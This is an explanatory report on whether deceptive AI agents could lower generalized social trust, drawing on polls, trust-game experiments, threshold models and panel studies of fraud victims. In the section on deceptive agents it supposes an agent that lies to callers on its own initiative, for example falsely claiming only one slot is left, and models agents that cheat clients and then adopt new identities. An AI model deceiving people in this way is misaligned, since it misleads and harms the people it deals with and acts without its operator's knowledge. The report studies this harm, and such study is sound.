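# Could Widespread Deceptive AI Agents Erode Generalized Social Trust?

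## What generalized trust is, how it is measured and where it stands

Generalized social trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. Social scientists have polled the public about it for more than half a century because much of ordinary life depends on dealings between strangers, such as when a landlord hands keys to a new tenant or a passer-by lends someone a phone. These dealings now include AI agents, which are AI systems that act for a person or organisation, for example by writing, calling, negotiating or buying. Some agents will deceive the people they deal with, which could lead those people, and others who hear about it, to trust people in general a little less. No study has measured this whole process, from an agent's deception to a fall in generalized trust, but there is evidence about parts of it.

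Generalized trust differs from particularized trust, which is trust in people one knows or in one's own group. In June 2026, the Marquette Law School Poll (2026), a national survey of American adults, found that 92% trusted their immediate family a great deal or a fair amount, and 79% trusted the people they work with. Only 34% had that much trust in a stranger who strikes up a conversation, and 6% in an unknown person who phones to sell something. Trust in sales callers is already so low that AI agents making such calls could hardly reduce it further.

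Institutional trust is trust in bodies such as courts, police, banks or the press, and it can change much faster than generalized trust. The share of Americans who trusted the federal government fell from 77% in October 1964 to 36% in December 1974, in polls compiled by the Pew Research Center (2025). Generalized trust in the United States has never dropped like that. The two kinds of trust are somewhat correlated. In *Americans’ Trust in One Another*, Silver, Keeter and colleagues (2025) found that people who trust others are twice as likely as those who don't to trust the federal government most of the time (22% against 11%). Researchers disagree about which kind of trust causes the other.

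### Trust and assurance

Suppose a woman buys a used phone from a stranger. If she meets him in a car park, pays cash and takes his word that the battery is fine, she relies on trust. If she buys the same phone through a website that holds her payment until she has tested it, she hardly needs to judge his character, because cheating would earn him nothing. *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (Toshio Yamagishi and Midori Yamagishi, 1994) calls this second kind of confidence assurance, and defines it as a perception that a partner's incentives will make him cooperate. It defines trust as a bias in how people judge a partner they know too little about. "Bias" is a neutral term here, meaning that a trusting person fills the gaps in her knowledge in the stranger's favour.

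The distinction was drawn to explain why surveys kept finding low trust in Japan when many observers thought Japanese business rested on unusually high trust. In *Cross-societal experimentation on trust*, Yamagishi cites national samples in which 47% of Americans but only 26% of Japanese said that people can be trusted, rather than that it is best to be on one's guard. Yamagishi's explanation was that Japanese dealings relied more on assurance, meaning that partners stay committed to each other for a long time and each has too much to lose by cheating. In an experiment described in The Conversation's *Are some cultures less trusting than others*, Japanese participants were more willing than British ones to make costly commitments to a relationship when doing so lowered their financial risk, which fits this explanation.

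People who stay committed to one partner miss better offers from people they don't know. Trust helps them leave a safe partner for a better one. When trust falls, strangers can still deal with one another if something else supplies assurance. Verification institutions, which are bodies or rules that check identity, quality or honesty, do this. But the checks cost money and take time, and people who lack access to them fall back on people they already know.

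### How researchers measure it

Most of what we know about trends in trust comes from a single survey question. It begins "Generally speaking, would you say" and offers two answers. One is that "most people can be trusted". The other, in the wording the US General Social Survey (GSS) has used since 1972, is that "you can't be too careful in dealing with people".

Someone can think most people are honest and still be careful with strangers, and survey answers show that many people do. About a third of Americans choose trust when the alternative is that "you can't be too careful", but 55% do when the alternative is that most people *can't* be trusted, according to the Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025) for its trust essay. Much the same groups are less trusting under either wording (younger people, poorer people and ethnic minorities), so the question is useful for comparing groups,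 but the overall level of trust depends heavily on the wording. This is a particular problem for studying AI deception, because someone who has learned to hang up and ring their bank back may well say that you can't be too careful without thinking any worse of people than before.

Answers also depend on whom respondents picture as "most people". In Marquette Law School Poll surveys from 2026, 54% of adults said that most people can be trusted, but only 34% said they could trust a stranger who starts a conversation. Some of those who answer yes must be picturing colleagues and neighbours. The political scientists Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel showed in 2011 that the group people imagine also varies by country, and is narrower in China and its neighbours than in rich Western countries, which makes international rankings less reliable than they look. It is unclear whether people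 picture the voices and accounts they meet online. The GSS now has an item closer to that (*intrust* in its codebook), on how far people trust those they communicate with on the internet but have never met. It first ran in 2024, so it has no trend yet.

Behavioural measures infer trust from what people do, so they don't depend on the wording of a question. In the trust game, which the economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995, two strangers play once and anonymously. The first player has a sum, say $10, and can send any part of it, *x*, to the second. The experimenter triples that amount, and the second player decides how much, *y*, to send back. The sender ends with 10 − *x* + *y* and the receiver with 3*x* − *y*, plus any sum he had at the start. A purely selfish receiver returns nothing, and a sender who expects that sends nothing. If she sends all $10 and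 he returns half of the $30, she gains $5 and he gains $15. Researchers use the amount sent to measure trust and the share returned to measure trustworthiness.

The amount sent in the trust game is an imperfect measure of trust, since a sender may also be generous or willing to take risks. It also does not correspond closely to the survey question. In a 2000 study of Harvard students, Edward Glaeser and colleagues used both measures and found that survey answers predicted how much people returned better than they predicted how much people sent. The survey question may therefore partly measure the respondent's own trustworthiness.

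Lost-wallet studies measure honesty outside the laboratory. In the largest, published in 2019, Alain Cohn and colleagues had assistants hand more than 17,000 "found" wallets to staff at banks, hotels, post offices and similar places in 40 countries, and counted how often the staff contacted the owner. Staff did so more often when the wallet held money. These results don't measure trust, but if researchers also ask people how likely they think a stranger is to return a wallet, they can compare the answers with the results to see whether people's distrust is accurate.

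### Where it stands

In the GSS, 46% of Americans said that most people can be trusted in 1972, and 34% said so in 2018. A Pew survey of nearly 37,000 adults in 2023–24 also found 34%. Silver and colleagues describe trust since 2018 as flat or even slightly up, regardless of how the question is worded. They also show that much of the long decline came from older, more trusting people dying while each recent birth cohort was less trusting than the one before. This process is slow and differs from a shock that changes the minds of adults.

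The GSS itself gives lower figures after 2018, but they cannot establish whether trust fell. Well-Being in America's *The Long Retreat of Trust*, an unsigned essay based on the survey's weighted data, reports 26% for 2022 and 25% for 2024. But the GSS moved from mostly face-to-face interviews to a mix of web, face-to-face and telephone. In the General Social Survey's *What's New in 2024*, its staff recommend a warning that apparent changes in 2021, 2022 and 2024 may come from the new methods. The 2024 result also differed on a variant of the question that only part of the sample received. The codebook entry for this variant, *trustnv*, shows that 217 people chose trust and 413 chose caution, which puts trust at 34% of the two groups before weighting, compared with the essay's 25%.

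The newest polls use the version of the question with "can't be trusted" as the alternative, and their results conflict. The Pew Research Center (2026) measured trust at 46% in November 2025, down from 55% in February of that year. Each survey had around 10,000 respondents, so sampling error cannot explain the nine-point drop. The Marquette poll found 51% in 2025 and 54% in 2026.

| Survey | Alternative to "can be trusted" | Readings |
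| --- | --- | --- |
| GSS, to 2018 | can't be too careful | 46% (1972), 34% (2018) |
| Pew, religion survey | can't be too careful | 34% (2023–24) |
| Pew Research Center panel | can't be trusted | 57% and 52% (2018), 53% (2020), 59% (2021), 55% (Feb 2025), 46% (Nov 2025) |
| Marquette Law School Poll | can't be trusted | 55% (2021), 52% (2024), 51% (2025), 54% (2026) |

A lasting collapse in 2025 therefore looks unlikely, though a dip is possible, since 2025 is also the low point of the Marquette series. Question order may also have lowered trust in Pew's November survey, where the published questionnaire puts the trust item straight after one about confidence in the future of the US political system. An AI effect of one or two points would not be detectable in a series that can move five points within one year (2018) and nine within another. Polls are thus weak evidence of whether AI agents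 have harmed trust, whether the results stay flat or fall.

In the 2026 Marquette Law School Poll, 77% of Americans born before 1960 said that most people can be trusted, compared with 35% of those born in the 2000s. The figure for that youngest group was only 23% in 2021, so its trust rose while generative AI was spreading. Part of the rise may reflect a change in who was polled, because in 2021 only those born by 2003 were old enough to take part. The poll also examined social media use, an earlier suspected cause of low trust. Heavy users are less trusting than light users, but they are also younger, and the pattern is inconsistent within each birth cohort.

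Elsewhere trust has often risen. World Values Survey figures cited by Silver and colleagues show rises of around 10 points or more over two decades in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. In Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don’t around the world* (2025), which covers 25 countries, the share who said most people can be trusted ranged from 83% in Sweden to 14% in Turkey. Since 2020 that share had risen by 13 points in Germany and 12 in Sweden, and fallen by 6 in France. Levels are lower when the alternative answer is that you need to be "very careful". On that wording, Our World in Data (2024) gives over 60% for the Nordic countries and as little as 5% for Colombia and Peru. During the two decades covered by the World Values Survey figures, email fraud and robocalls spread through rich countries on a huge scale. This did not prevent trust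 from rising, though it may have kept trust from rising further.

### From a deceptive agent to a loss

A deceptive AI agent is one that gives people false beliefs to serve a goal, whether or not its operator ordered the deception. This definition doesn't depend on whether the system has intentions. It excludes simple errors. An agent that gives the wrong train time because its data are out of date misleads the traveller, but it isn't deceptive, because the false belief doesn't serve a goal.

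In the familiar kind of deception, the operator orders it, as when a fraudster has a voice agent pose as a bank. In other cases, the operator asks only for a result and the system deceives people on its own to get it. For example, a firm might tell its agent to fill appointment slots, and the agent might start falsely telling callers that only one is left because that gets them to book. Laws against fraud and checks on who is calling target dishonest operators. They do much less about an honest firm whose agent lies without its knowledge. The person at the other end of the call usually cannot tell whether the operator ordered the deception.

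For either sort of deception to lower generalized trust and do damage that way, several things have to happen in turn:

1. People meet deception by AI agents.
2. They notice it, or hear of it from others.
3. They blame a wider group than the deceiver. This spread of distrust to people who did not deceive is carry-over.
4. They act on the distrust, for instance by refusing calls or turning down offers.
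5. They, or the honest people they now avoid, lose something.

Each link needs its own evidence, because any of them can fail while the others hold. A count of fraudulent calls measures only exposure. If nobody detects a lie, the victim loses money but trusts others as much as before, so more skilful agents could do more direct harm but less harm to trust. News of deception can also lower trust among people whom no agent has deceived. In the Marquette poll, 82% of adults said that Americans' trust in one another is shrinking, although the poll's own measure of trust has barely moved since 2021.

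The effect on generalized trust probably depends most on carry-over, meaning whether a deceived person comes to think worse of people in general. She may instead distrust only AI callers, all unknown callers, or the company whose name the agent used, and then her generalized trust has not fallen. As an illustration, if half the population met such deception in a year, half of those people noticed, and a tenth of those who noticed stopped believing that most people can be trusted, the trusting share would drop by 2.5 percentage points. If only one in a hundred of those who noticed stopped believing it, the drop would be 0.25 points.

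People's beliefs about strangers also don't always predict how they act or whether they lose by it. Many people who think well of strangers don't answer calls from unknown numbers. If the caller is a fraudster, they lose nothing and may save a good deal of money, but they can also miss an important call, such as one from a hospital.

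## Theory: how much deception trust can absorb

In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, the sociologist James Coleman argued that a rational person weighs every decision to trust as she would a bet, considering what she could gain, what she could lose, and how likely the other party is to be trustworthy. When an unknown number calls, for example, the decision to answer depends on what an honest call would bring, what she could lose to a fraudulent one, and how common fraudulent calls are. One of Coleman's own examples is a manager at Hambros, a London merchant bank, who committed £200,000 within minutes when a Norwegian shipowner phoned to ask for it. The manager knew exactly how much he could lose, had only a rough idea of what the shipowner's future business was worth, and knew least about the chance of repayment.

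### The threshold

Suppose an honest dealing with a stranger gains someone *G*, a dishonest one loses her *L*, and a share *q* of strangers deceive. Refusing to deal brings her nothing. Trusting brings her, on average,

(1 − *q*) × *G* − *q* × *L*

which is above zero only while *q* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). Coleman writes the same condition as odds: the chance that the stranger is honest, divided by the chance that he isn't, must exceed *L*/*G*. So the threshold depends only on how large the possible loss is relative to the possible gain. If the two are equal, trust pays until half of all strangers deceive. If the loss is 20 times the gain, trust stops paying once more than one stranger in 21 deceives.

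AI agents change *q*. If a share *a* of strangers are agents that deceive at rate *d*, and humans deceive at rate *h*, then

*q* = *a* × *d* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

In an invented case, *G* is 10, *L* is 200, humans deceive 2% of the time, and half of all strangers are agents. The threshold is 10/210, or about 4.8%.

| Deception rate of agents (*d*) | Deception rate of all strangers (*q*) | Average value of trusting everyone | Best policy if agents and humans look alike | Value of recognising agents |
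| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agents | 2% | 5.80 | Trust | – |
| 5% | 3.5% | 2.65 | Trust | 0.25 |
| 7.5% | 4.75% | about 0 | Either | about 2.9 |
| 10% | 6% | −2.60 | Refuse | 2.90 |

Humans are as honest in the bottom row as in the top row, but dealing with everyone is no longer worthwhile. Over 1,000 encounters, 60 deceptions would lose 12,000 and 940 honest dealings would gain 9,400. Someone who refuses everyone avoids the 60 deceivers but also turns away 490 honest humans and 450 honest agents.

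The result depends heavily on what share of strangers are agents. If a tenth were agents, they would have to deceive almost 30% of the time before trust stopped being worthwhile. If nine-tenths were agents, about 5% would be enough. Occasional deception can therefore matter if agents are nearly everywhere, but only when the possible loss is as large relative to the gain as it is here. With a possible loss of 50 instead of 200, the overall threshold rises to about 17%, and agents making up half of all strangers would have to deceive 31% of the time. An agent that falsely tells callers only one appointment is left does them little harm, so people could meet many such lies and still do well to trust. Fraud that can empty a bank account could make trust unwise even if it were much rarer.

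If people can recognise agents, they can deal only with humans. Half of their encounters are then worth 5.8 each and the other half nothing, for an average of 2.9. Recognition can't be worth more than that in this example, because without it people can refuse everyone and get zero. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that users will spend money or accept inconvenience to use spaces where they know the other party is human. In the example, such spaces should be worth very little to them until agents become quite dishonest. At a 5% deception rate, the losses people avoid by refusing agents are only slightly larger than the gains they miss, and below 4.8% agents are worth dealing with.

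People can also check a stranger before relying on them. Suppose a check reduces the payoff by 5 and always exposes a deceiver. Without agents, checking isn't worthwhile, since a checked encounter brings 4.8 and an unchecked one 5.8. When agents deceive 10% of the time, a checked encounter still brings 4.4, so agents reduce the value of an encounter by 1.4 rather than eliminating it. Some recent models treat trust as a decision to check less. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), the successful players monitor a partner until the partner has proved reliable, and only occasionally after that. *Trust or Check?* (2026) applies this idea to users of AI systems. Such strategies survived when monitoring took little effort, but keeping the systems' creators honest required strong punishment. Both models rely on repeated dealings, so they apply less well to a stranger who calls once.

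People don't follow the threshold closely. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes experiments in which participants could keep $5 or pass it to a stranger, which turned it into $20. The stranger then returned $10 or kept everything. Participants also estimated how likely the stranger was to return the $10, and named the odds they would need to risk $5 in a lottery with the same prizes. Based on these answers, only 30% should have trusted the stranger, but 64% did in one study and 56% in the other. Dunning and colleagues attribute the excess to a social norm against insulting strangers, since refusing implies that the other person is dishonest. This norm gives trust some protection when deception rises, but it may give less when people suspect there is no human to insult.

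Other experiments suggest that people dislike being cheated by a person more than losing the same money by chance. *Trust Games and Beyond* reviews one in which participants trusted 63% of the time when a computer drew the partner's decision at random and 49% of the time when a human had made it, though men accounted for the difference and other studies have found conflicting results. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* (Evans and Krueger, 2014) found that people focus on what they themselves could win or lose and give too little weight to how tempted the other side is to cheat. If AI makes cheating easier, people may therefore be slow to become less trusting, and lose more money in the meantime.

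### When honest people leave

The example has so far assumed that honest strangers stay. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how dishonesty can drive them away. Owners of used cars know how good their cars are and buyers don't, so buyers resort to pooling, which means treating good and bad sellers alike. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should sell. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw too, and the average car is worth only 0.56 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth less to a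 buyer than the price, so nobody trades. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives away as well as the money that cheats take.

Something similar can happen to the strangers in the worked example. When agents deceive 5% of the time, 1,000 encounters include 35 deceivers, and trusting a stranger is still worthwhile on average. But an encounter is now worth 2.65 instead of 5.8, so people will offer strangers less money or time, and some honest strangers will stop trying. If 270 of the 490 honest humans give up, the same 35 deceivers will be among only 730 strangers, which puts their share just above the threshold.

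Honesty may also decline. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) models networks in which AI agents advertise their own reliability. It proves that if nobody verifies the advertisements, unreliable providers copy the claims of reliable ones at no cost, and customers judge them all by the average. Providers therefore have no reason to invest in becoming reliable. In *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an agent can exploit a good reputation by cheating its clients and then starting again under a new identity. The less a new identity costs, the more tempting this becomes. In both models the deception rate *d* depends on the rules under which agents operate, so it is not a fixed property of the technology.

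Pooling can also do much less damage than it does in Akerlof's model. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Before language models spread, employers valued proposals tailored to the job. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring took effort and was easier for more able workers, so employers could infer something about ability from it. Once AI could tailor a proposal in seconds, tailoring no longer predicted who would complete the job.

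Galdin and Silbert then used data from before language models to simulate the same market without this signal. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, but the total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%. Employers came out slightly ahead, and the best workers bore most of the loss. Using AI to write a proposal isn't necessarily deceptive, but the employer faces the same problem of telling good from bad. Employers in the simulation kept hiring because an average freelancer was still worth hiring, so the market stayed on the safe side of the threshold described in the worked example.

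### The feedback trap

Someone who stops trusting strangers also stops learning whether they are trustworthy. She usually finds out if a stranger she trusted cheated her, but not if one she refused would have been honest. Experience therefore corrects mistaken trust much more reliably than mistaken distrust.

The psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested this in a 2010 study in *Psychological Science*. According to Jeremy Dean's summary, *The Trust Gap*, 120 participants watched 56 short videos of other players and decided each time whether to hand over €7.50. If they did, the pot grew to €30, and the other player decided whether to give them half. One group learned the other player's choice only when they had trusted him, as in ordinary life. A second group learned it every time, and a third never did.

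Participants thought that 52% of the players would share, but 80% did. Paying participants for accurate guesses didn't correct their pessimism. Among those who always learned the outcome, the estimate rose to 71%, and they handed over the money 70.1% of the time. Those who learned it only after trusting remained more cynical. The possible gain and loss were both €7.50, so trusting would break even if half the players shared, and the average participant's initial estimate was almost at that point. At the true rate, trusting earned an extra €4.50 per video on average. The study shows that feedback received only after trusting fails to correct existing pessimism. It doesn't show that a wave of deception would create such pessimism, but it gives a reason to expect that any that did arise would last.

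The worked example shows how the trap could spread. Suppose agents deceive 5% of the time, so that trusting strangers is still worthwhile, and each person judges strangers only by their own last 20 dealings with them. About half of people will have met at least one deceiver. One in 20 is 5%, which is above the threshold, so they stop dealing with strangers and never discover that they were unlucky. Some of the other half will be unlucky later and stop too. Even without agents, a third of people would have stopped by this point, so agents only add to the number who fall into the trap.

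People also hear about strangers from others, which can help or hurt. *When distrust is misplaced, social and democratic bonds weaken* points out that people who distrust someone pass on their suspicion, while the person they avoid gets fewer chances to show he is reliable. Coleman noticed a similar pattern among professors in Columbia University's sociology department, who rarely dealt with students directly and relied on each other's opinions of them. A student's reputation would climb, then collapse almost overnight after one professor saw disappointing work.

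Some pessimism may be self-protection. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* describes the view that people underestimate how trustworthy strangers are in order to be on the safe side. In the worked example, wrongly trusting loses 200 and wrongly refusing loses only 10, so caution is sensible, but the threshold for trusting already accounts for that difference. Someone who also exaggerates the number of deceivers counts the same danger twice and will keep refusing long after the agents have become honest.

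### Whether distrust stays in one place

The trap is much weaker if people limit their distrust to the kind of interaction in which they were deceived. A woman cheated by a voice agent can stop answering unknown numbers and still deal with shopkeepers, new colleagues and other parents at her child's school, who keep giving her evidence that strangers are mostly honest. Coleman thought that people who withdraw trust in one area of life tend to place it in another, because they miss what trust used to bring them. He cited the Poles who lost faith in their government and turned to the trade union Solidarity. His cases are suggestive, but he chose them to illustrate the point, so they don't test it.

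*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model of this kind for the news. Readers want accurate information, and AI fakes make every outlet less accurate. A careful outlet can keep its loss of accuracy to a fraction of its rivals'. Trust in every outlet falls, but the careful outlet's advantage grows, and demand for it rises if it is trustworthy enough.

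Campante and colleagues tested the idea with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. In early 2025, 17,199 readers, nearly all of them subscribers, took one of two quizzes. In one, readers tried to tell AI-generated pictures from real photographs, and got only 28% right. In the other, they tried to identify where photographs had been taken. The AI quiz lowered trust in news sources by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself also fell. Yet readers who took the AI quiz visited the paper's site 2.5% more often over the next three days, and after five months they were about one percentage point more likely to still subscribe. When the researchers surveyed 1,683 readers in February 2026, they found no remaining effect on concern about misinformation.

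Distrust spread only slightly to a newspaper that had deceived nobody, and readers relied on the paper more than before. It is less clear that this applies to strangers, because an unknown caller, unlike a newspaper, has no name or record that people can return to.

Employers on Freelancer.com also seem to have limited their distrust to cover letters. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that after the site introduced an AI tool for writing the letters, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. Employers turned to work histories instead of giving up on freelancers. Work histories may be a poor substitute, however. Galdin and Silbert estimate that what employers can see about workers, including their reputation on the site, explains only about 3% of the differences in ability.

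*Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (2026) assumes that trust is a single stock that everyone shares, whereas in the model of Campante and colleagues each outlet has its own. In the paper's simulation, people who pay attention to misinformation deplete the shared stock, and the lower level then affects everyone's later choices, so distrust spreads through the whole population. Neither simulation nor theory can establish which assumption is closer to how people treat strangers.

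Which of the two happens depends on whether people can easily and reliably tell which strangers belong to the group that deceives more, and whether they blame that group. In the worked example, where agents deceive 10% of the time, someone who can recognise agents refuses them and goes on trusting humans. Someone who can't recognise them, but knows that they are the problem, refuses everyone while still believing that 98% of humans are honest, so her behaviour changes without any loss of generalized trust. Only someone who mistakes the agents for people concludes that 6% of people deceive, when the true figure is 2%. Experiments with hidden AI partners can measure how often people make this mistake.

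Even she could still say that most people can be trusted, since 94% of the strangers she meets are honest. Her new caution would show up mainly in surveys that offer "you can't be too careful" as the other answer.

Recognition also disadvantages people who can't prove who they are. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this for political recordings. As more genuine recordings carry a verifiable record of their origin, a recording without one becomes more suspect, even if it is real. For strangers, the arithmetic is the same as when honest people give up. If agents deceive 5% of the time and 270 of the 490 honest humans move to a verified channel, trusting strangers in the open one is no longer worthwhile. The 220 who stay, perhaps because they have no smartphone or identity papers, are as honest as those who left, but strangers now have good reason to refuse them.

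## Panel surveys: what being cheated does to trust, and for how long

If people who stop trusting strangers also stop learning about them, one bad experience could lower someone's trust for good. Panel surveys can show whether this happens. Because the same people answer them repeatedly, researchers can distinguish someone who lost trust after being cheated from someone who never had much, which they can't do with a single poll. Panel results so far suggest that being cheated lowers trust only a little, if at all, and that victims mostly recover.

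### Settled early or revised throughout life

Researchers have long disagreed about whether an adult's trust in strangers can change permanently. The political scientist Eric Uslaner argues that people learn trust mainly from their parents and keep roughly the same level for life. If he is right, being defrauded might lower an adult's trust for a while, but it would later return to its earlier level.

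Others think that adults keep revising their trust in response to experience, and much of their evidence comes from migrants. Peter Thisted Dinesen, a Danish political scientist, and his colleagues found that migrants' trust tends to move towards the average of their new country, which would not happen if upbringing alone determined it. The shift is larger among their children and grandchildren.

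Migration is an imperfect test, however. People who choose to migrate may be unusually open to strangers. The larger shift among their children and grandchildren fits both views, because they grew up in the new country. Migrating also replaces a person's courts, employers and neighbours, which is a much bigger change than being deceived a few times at home.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested the two views by asking which of a person's earlier answers best predicts a later one. Suppose a woman rates her trust in people at 7 out of 10 in one interview and at 4 two years later. If she has really changed her mind, the best guess for her third answer is 4. If she has a settled view and was just having a bad week, both earlier answers are equally informative and the best guess is 5.5. The test combines the two possibilities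 in one equation:

*y*₃ = *α* + *φβy*₂ + (1 − *φ*)*βy*₁

Here *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ are the three answers, *α* is a constant, and *β* measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. The key number is *φ*, the weight on the more recent of the two earlier answers. It is 0.5 if views are settled and moves towards 1 if changes last.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 items from the General Social Survey, whose panels between 2006 and 2014 interviewed people three times over four years. One item was a scale combining questions on how trustworthy, fair and helpful people are. Across all the items, the answers fitted settled views better. Most of the change was either temporary or measurement error, and lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people. The method is biased towards this result, though, because random errors in answering look the same as temporary changes of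 mind and pull *φ* towards 0.5.

Four years may also be too short to see slow change. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) used six long-running panels and found that adults do make lasting changes in their attitudes and values, partly depending on what has happened to them before. But these changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers also moved a lot from year to year. Both results suggest that most changes in an adult's answers will fade, but they differ on how much remains.

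### What happened to victims

The closest evidence on deception comes from China. *Trust No More?* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 2012 to 2020 data from the China Family Panel Studies, a national survey that returns to the same people every two years. It found that fraud victims were less likely than comparable people to say that most people can be trusted. The difference lasted for up to two years, after which victims' trust tended to recover.

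The fall was statistically significant, but in a sample of 21,803 people even a small fall can be. "Up to two years" is imprecise because the interviews were two years apart, so trust could have recovered after six months or twenty months. The Chinese question also offers carefulness as the alternative to trust, so part of the fall may only be caution.

Victims may also have been less trusting before the fraud, since Xia and colleagues adjusted only for demographic and economic differences. But a long-standing difference wouldn't have disappeared two years later, so the recovery suggests that the fraud itself caused at least part of the fall.

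A German panel gives a better idea of how much trust changes. *Victimization and Its Consequences for Well-Being* (Janssen, Oberwittler and Koeber, 2020) followed 2,928 residents of Cologne and Essen, who rated their trust in most people from 0 to 10 in spring 2014 and again 18 months later. In between, 37% suffered at least one property crime, a category that included scams and being cheated in a purchase as well as theft, burglary and damage. Another category covered violence, threats and sexual assault. The table gives the change in trust associated with each experience, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), with a 95% range calculated from the published standard errors.

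| Experience between the interviews | Change in trust | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Property crime or scam, once | +0.03 | −0.06 to +0.12 |
| Property crime or scam, more than once | +0.02 | −0.07 to +0.10 |
| Violence or threats, once | −0.13 | −0.23 to −0.02 |
| Violence or threats, more than once | −0.29 | −0.40 to −0.17 |
| Financial loss | +0.05 | −0.03 to +0.13 |
| Severe illness | −0.05 | −0.14 to +0.04 |

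In the German survey, violence lowered trust, but property crime had no detectable effect, even on repeat victims. The survey's property category combines scams with crimes such as bicycle theft, so it could hide an effect of scams. If a quarter of these victims had been scammed, and each scam lowered trust by 0.2 standard deviations, the average effect across the category would be −0.05, which the data can't rule out. A drop that faded within a few months would also be hard to detect in interviews 18 months apart. The German result is therefore compatible with the Chinese one if the effect of fraud is modest or short-lived.

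The German panel also shows how a single survey can mislead. People who went on to suffer several property crimes were already 0.14 standard deviations less trusting at the first interview. At the second interview, after the crimes, the gap was 0.12. A researcher who had seen only the second interview might have blamed the crimes for the gap.

Much of the research on fraud victims has this weakness. *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization* (Bai, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and concluded that fraud causes "lasting trust erosion", among other harms. Most of the studies questioned victims only once. The review lists only the Chinese study as longitudinal, and that study found that trust recovered.

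Two other studies help in judging how reliable the German figures are. According to Janssen and colleagues, *Negative Experiences and Trust* (Bauer, 2015), which was designed to isolate the causal effect of victimization, found no substantial effect on generalized trust. *When does criminal victimization undermine generalized trust?* (2024) tested whether effects were larger among people who had suffered severe or repeated crimes. It gave extra weight to non-victims who most resembled the victims and accounted for how trusting each person had been at the first interview.

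That study used two groups of people from two German cities: 3,401 interviewed in 2014 and 2015, and 2,932 interviewed in 2020 and 2021. The first group appears to come from the same panel that Janssen and colleagues used, so the second is the more useful check. Violence and some kinds of repeated victimization had stronger effects only in the first group. The study also warns that its estimates for the most heavily victimized people are less reliable, since few non-victims resemble them. So even the effect of violence in the table is less certain than its range suggests.

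The recovery in China is evidence against a strong version of the feedback trap, in which victims' trust would have stayed low. Perhaps colleagues and shopkeepers went on treating the victims honestly, or perhaps the victims' trust returned to a level set in childhood. Either process could fail if deception never let up. A victim who recovers from one fraud over two years would have less chance to recover if a new agent tried to cheat her every month. In the German panel, repeated violence lowered trust more than a single incident did, but repeated property crime did not.

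The kind of fraud may matter too. Bai and colleagues found that victims' distress was more closely related to manipulation and betrayal than to how much money they lost. That suggests an AI agent that befriends someone for weeks before asking for money would cause more distress than one that sends a fake delivery notice. But greater distress need not mean lower trust. In the German panel, severe illness and financial loss clearly lowered people's mood without changing their trust, and violence had the opposite pattern.

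### How much victims could lower average trust

The effect on a whole country depends on how many people are cheated. Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance surveyed 5,173 American adults in early 2026 and found that 6% had been scammed in 2025, equivalent to about 15 million people nationwide (Malek Ash, 2026, *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*). Another 4% lived with someone who had been. Over a longer period, 24% had been scammed at some point in adulthood. More than half of the scams cost $500 or less, but a few very large ones raised the average loss to $5,578.

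These figures allow a rough estimate of how much scams could lower average trust through their victims alone. If a different 6% of adults are scammed each year, and their trust stays low for the full two years of the Chinese study, then 12% of adults are affected at any time.

Two figures from the German panel give a range for the size of the effect. The lower one, 0.07 standard deviations, is about the largest fall in trust consistent with the data on property crime. On a yes-or-no question where about half of people choose trust, a fall of that size would move about 3 in 100 victims from trust to distrust. The higher one, the 0.29 for repeated violence, would move about 11 in 100. The share of all adults who trust most people would then be 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points lower than if nobody were scammed.

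Both figures are deliberately pessimistic, since the German panel's estimate of property crime's effect on trust is zero or slightly positive. On the same assumptions, if AI agents tripled the number of victims, average trust would fall by up to another 2.7 points. That drop would matter, but it would be hard to detect in polls.

Gallup's count leaves out people who never realised that an agent had deceived them, and probably most people who were told only small lies. It also doesn't measure generalized trust. Victims' comments suggest that many became less willing to buy online or deal with unfamiliar businesses, which is a fairly specific kind of caution.

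The survey also shows why comparisons between groups can mislead. Black and Hispanic adults reported more scams in 2025 than white adults (8% and 9%, against 5%). Silver and colleagues report that in Pew's 2023–24 survey, 21% of Black and 23% of Hispanic adults said most people can be trusted, compared with 40% of white adults. Even if every additional victim in 2025 had lost all trust in people, that would explain at most four points of the 17-to-19-point gap in trust.

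### Changed minds and new generations

Pew has also re-interviewed people from the general population, whether or not anyone had cheated them. More than 4,000 Americans answered its trust question in March 2020 and again in February 2025, as Silver and colleagues describe. A quarter gave a different answer the second time, with 14% gaining trust and 11% losing it. People who weren't financially comfortable were more likely to lose trust.

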